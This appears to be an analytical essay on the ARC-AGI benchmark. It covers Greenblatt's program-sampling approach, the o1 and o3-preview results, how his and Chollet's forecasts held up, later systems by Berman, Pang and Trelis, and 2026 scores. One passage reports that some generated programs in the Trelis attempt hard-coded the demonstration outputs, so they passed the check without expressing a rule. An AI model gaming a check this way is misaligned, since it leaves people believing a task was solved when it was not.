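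OpenAI had published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. ARC Prize wrote that Greenblatt had found an "identical" relationship on ARC-AGI. Only the shape of the curve is the same, and very different kinds of search can produce it, so the comparison is not evidence that o1 works like Greenblatt's method.

ARC Prize described o1 as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", and expected such models to keep struggling with problems that require entirely new reasoning. But it also wrote that writing intermediate steps lets a model combine the programs it has learned, and that this helps it adapt.

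### o3-preview

Three months later, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced the results of o3-preview.

| Set | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private evaluation set | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The larger runs used 1,024 samples instead of 6, and about 172 times as much computing. That is almost seven and a half doublings, each of which added about 1.6 points on the semi-private set. Greenblatt gained twice as much per doubling with GPT-4o, but gains have to shrink when scores are this close to 100%.

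Even with six samples, o3-preview scored 33 points more than Greenblatt's method on the same set. It also used fewer tokens, about 335,000 per task compared with about 4.9 million for the 8,160 samples in Greenblatt's full run. The o3-preview run that scored 87.5% used about 57 million.

OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. The tasks in that set are meant for training, so OpenAI broke no rule by using them. But Greenblatt had not trained GPT-4o on anything, so better reasoning may not account for the whole difference between the two scores.

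OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. Customers could not use the tested version, whose scores had caused the excitement. According to ARC Prize's later analysis of o3 and o4-mini, the released model solved only a little over half of the semi-private tasks at medium effort.

### Scoring the forecasts

After the o3 announcement, Greenblatt commented under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that his predictions looked "pretty reasonable, maybe a bit underconfident in AI progress". He estimated that o3-preview, at about $20 per task, matched online workers on the semi-private set. He thought OpenAI had probably put far less into ARC-AGI specifically than the team, year and $10 million in his forecast, though the model benefited from other advances in reinforcement learning. He had not expected OpenAI to target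 the benchmark.

The forecast of an 85% score narrowly failed within his cost limit, since the cheaper run scored 82.8% on the public set. He said he should probably have given it a probability above 35%, depending on how much of OpenAI's other work counted.

Strictly speaking, nobody has tested the forecasts about fine-tuning GPT-4o. They are about what a team could do with that model, and it is unclear from ARC Prize's account how closely o3 is related to it. Greenblatt's favourable verdict is reasonable as a judgement about the speed of progress, but weaker as evidence about abilities hidden in GPT-4o.

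Whether Chollet's forecast came true depends on which run counts. The expensive run passed 80% six months after the interview, and the cheaper one fell short on the semi-private set. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold faced the same difficulty with the market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which had a cost limit of roughly $10,000 and resolved to "no" for the start of 2025. One commenter had pointed out that o3 passed 85% only by greatly exceeding the limit.

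### Two accounts of the same model

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He wrote in his analysis for ARC Prize that earlier language models could fetch stored programs but could not recombine them into new ones for unfamiliar tasks, and that "the o series of models fixes that". He interpreted o3's chain of reasoning as a program written in natural language, and he thought the model searched among many such programs. On this account, o3 succeeded because it used the approach he had long recommended.

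He acknowledged that o3 differed from his original proposal in two ways. A computer cannot run instructions written in English to see whether they work, so a model has to evaluate them, and it may get this wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, had learned by playing against itself.

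In what he labeled speculation, Chollet suggested that o3 might explore branching lines of reasoning, much as AlphaZero explores sequences of moves, with a second model scoring them. He used this to explain why a single task could take tens of millions of tokens. ARC Prize's own figures suggest a simpler explanation. Both o3 runs on the semi-private set used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger total came from drawing 1,024 samples instead of six. o3 may still have searched within each sample, but the token count is not evidence that it did.

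Others could equally see o3 as a language model improving as expected. Greenblatt had predicted that ARC-AGI would be "one benchmark among many that just gets solved by scale". In a footnote he defined language models as systems that rely heavily on pretraining and basically continue the current paradigm, which arguably includes o3. Chollet replied in effect that scale was not the cause, because nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power.

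Chollet's point about the word "scale" is fair, since the o series added a new kind of training. But Greenblatt's 70% forecast explicitly allowed the engineers to use reinforcement learning, and he expected models to need tools and scaffolding.

ARC Prize's account also changed. In September it wrote that o1 had not departed from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve to data. In December Chollet credited the whole o series, which includes o1, with fixing the basic limitation of language models. Changing one's mind after a surprising result is sensible, but the explanation of o3 as program search came after the result, so it was not a prediction that the result confirmed.

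### What became of the method

Within six months, Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, built directly on Greenblatt's approach. He had read about the 43% score and wondered whether models might solve the puzzles if someone "poked and prodded" them enough. He adapted one of Greenblatt's prompts and, as Greenblatt had, supplied the grids in several formats, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. His system wrote at most 500 programs per task and revised the best ones over several generations.

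Berman also changed the revision step. If 30 programs solve the first two demonstrations and only one other program solves the third, a system that revises the ten best programs will discard the only one that solves the third. He therefore put several programs into one prompt, including at least one that solved each demonstration if any did, and asked the model to combine them.

ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives Berman's verified score as 53.6% on the semi-private set, where Claude scored 14% by itself. His system beat Greenblatt's 43% with about a quarter of the 2,048 programs that ARC Prize attributes to that run. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the extra generations. Berman compared one generation of 200 programs with four generations of 50 on 60 training tasks. The four generations solved 45 tasks instead of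 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

Despite his success, he did not accept the capability reading. He concluded that language models make educated guesses and cannot truly deduce anything, and that ARC-AGI suits them because a computer can check the guesses. He compared them to a parrot that repeats more correct statements if it lives in a courthouse than in a madhouse.

In 2025 Berman switched his system from writing Python programs to writing English instructions. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules in ARC-AGI-2 are often too complicated to express neatly in code. The new system prompts Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, for up to 40 sets of instructions per task. Other copies of Grok 4 apply each set to the demonstration inputs, and the set is scored by how many outputs are correct. The system solved 79.6% of ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per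 task and 29.4% of ARC-AGI-2, where the best language models on their own scored 16%.

English instructions only help if the model can follow them accurately, and a weaker model's own mistakes would spoil the check. Berman still found obvious failures in Grok 4, which could spend 20 minutes on a puzzle and then describe a lopsided object as symmetrical. But by then he thought reinforcement learning could make models reason consistently, which he had doubted a year earlier.

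Berman may have been wrong to see Python as an obstacle. Eric Pang also used Grok 4 in 2025 but kept to Python, and his system gradually built a library of useful functions (Chollet and colleagues describe the two systems side by side). Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that Pang scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as Berman.

In Trelis's own attempt, two developers spent three months extending SOAR, Pourcel and colleagues' system for training a model on its own programs, to ARC-AGI-2. Their best entry used a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and made 64 attempts and 32 revisions per task. It scored only 1.67%, or two tasks out of 120. Revising programs never beat sampling more of them. Between 5 and 20% of the programs hard-coded the demonstration outputs, so they passed the check without expressing any rule.

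The developers also lacked training data. Even with much stronger models, including GPT-5, they had found fully correct programs for only eight of the 120 public evaluation tasks. They suspected that some tasks' rules are awkward to write in code, but noted that Pang's result is evidence against this.

### The same method with a better model

Nobody seems to have run Greenblatt's exact method on a next-generation model, so the 60% and 30% forecasts have no official outcome. Some later systems are more relevant to those forecasts than others.

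| System | Model | What differs from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not a next-generation model; several rounds of revision |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | English instead of Python, and the model does the checking |
| Pang, 2025 | Grok 4 | Harder puzzles; a growing library of functions |
| Trelis, 2025 | Qwen, 14 billion weights | Harder puzzles, a much weaker model and 96 programs per task |

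Pang's system matches the forecast most closely because it kept the central idea of running Python programs on the demonstrations and used a much better model. A system that solves nearly 30% of ARC-AGI-2 should do far better on the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The Trelis result is least relevant to the forecast because the developers used a weaker model rather than a stronger one.

The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's harness had effectively solved ARC-AGI-1 by November 2025, according to the company's results. The harness runs and corrects code and combines several attempts, an approach broadly similar to Greenblatt's.

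The 60% forecast would almost certainly have come true with a model from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% without any harness, well above typical online workers, and sampling programs from it would be very unlikely to lower its score below theirs. But because the model could beat those workers on its own, its success with program sampling would have been little evidence about the method. The forecast would have been most informative with a model that failed on its own but succeeded in Greenblatt's scaffold, and such models did not stay at the frontier for long.

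Some systems still write code, but in a different way. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-year prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays the games by writing and running Python one step at a time. Some larger models now do something similar in their reasoning. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for planning moves. ARC Prize compared this shorthand to a domain-specific language, which people had supplied for the brute-force searches of 2020.

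### Scores at the end of 2026

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models, and now ARC-AGI-2 doesn't either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the score and reports that it won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. These are offline competition systems, not commercial models.

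For the games of ARC-AGI-3, the same release gives scores for commercial models with the standard harness and with the provider's harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, so the Grand Prize for the games remains unclaimed.

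In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the Grand Prize score on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 was now mostly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently still required fundamental science and new ideas. Eleven months later, four teams reached that score within the competition's limits. Either the efficiency problem was also largely engineering, or researchers found the new ideas quickly. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, both of which researchers were already using in 2024.

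### Whether only failure counts

Critics object that sceptics treated models' failures on ARC-AGI as highly significant and then discounted their successes. In 2019 Chollet presented the puzzles as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". In June 2024 he told Patel that only their resistance to memorisation made them hard for language models. Six months later, when o3-preview did well, ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark "is not an acid test for AGI".

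The objection has a basis in probability. Suppose someone gives even odds that models can work out new rules, and expects them to fail the puzzles with a probability of 80%. If a failure would lower their confidence from 50% to 40%, a success has to raise it to 90%, because the two results, weighted by how likely they are, must average out to the starting point:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

To be consistent, someone who expects to lose confidence in a view after a failure should also expect to gain some after a success. If two people would lose the same amount of confidence after a failure, the one who thought failure was more likely should gain more after a success.

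A system with general intelligence should pass the test, but systems without it may pass too. If a system with the ability passes 95% of the time and one without it passes 60% of the time, a failure is eight times as likely to come from a system without the ability, while a success is only about 1.6 times as likely to come from a system with it. There is some evidence that ARC-AGI-1 is a test like this. On the day of the o3 announcement, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set.

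Only someone who already thought a system could pass without the ability can consistently give this reply. Chollet did think so, since he had warned that developers could cheat by training on enough similar puzzles. But he could not consistently argue from GPT-4o's failures as if the puzzles were nearly immune to memorisation, because the easier they are to pass by other means, the less of a special obstacle they are to models that memorise.

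The charge of inconsistency is weaker against what Chollet wrote about o3. He treated its success as informative and said that people would have to revise all their intuitions about AI. He denied that o3 was AGI, but that is a much stronger claim than that it can adapt to new puzzles. His criterion for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, so releasing a new one after each success is the intended procedure. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people also find that hard, failing it will not count against a model under Chollet's criterion.

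Later results also cast doubt on how much the models' failures had shown. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games until it could keep its reasoning between moves. OpenAI reports that the same model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. A sceptic who took the low score to mean that the model couldn't handle anything new would have been wrong, because it was already producing new mathematics.

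Greenblatt argued for a smaller change in views than his critics sometimes assumed. In the comments on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he wrote that the result should matter mainly to people who believed language models could not do general learning and reasoning, and so could not solve hard ARC-AGI problems at all. He had some sympathy with people who thought the benchmark was unrepresentative and would have kept their views after almost any score on it. Their position is consistent if they had not taken GPT-4o's 9% as evidence either.
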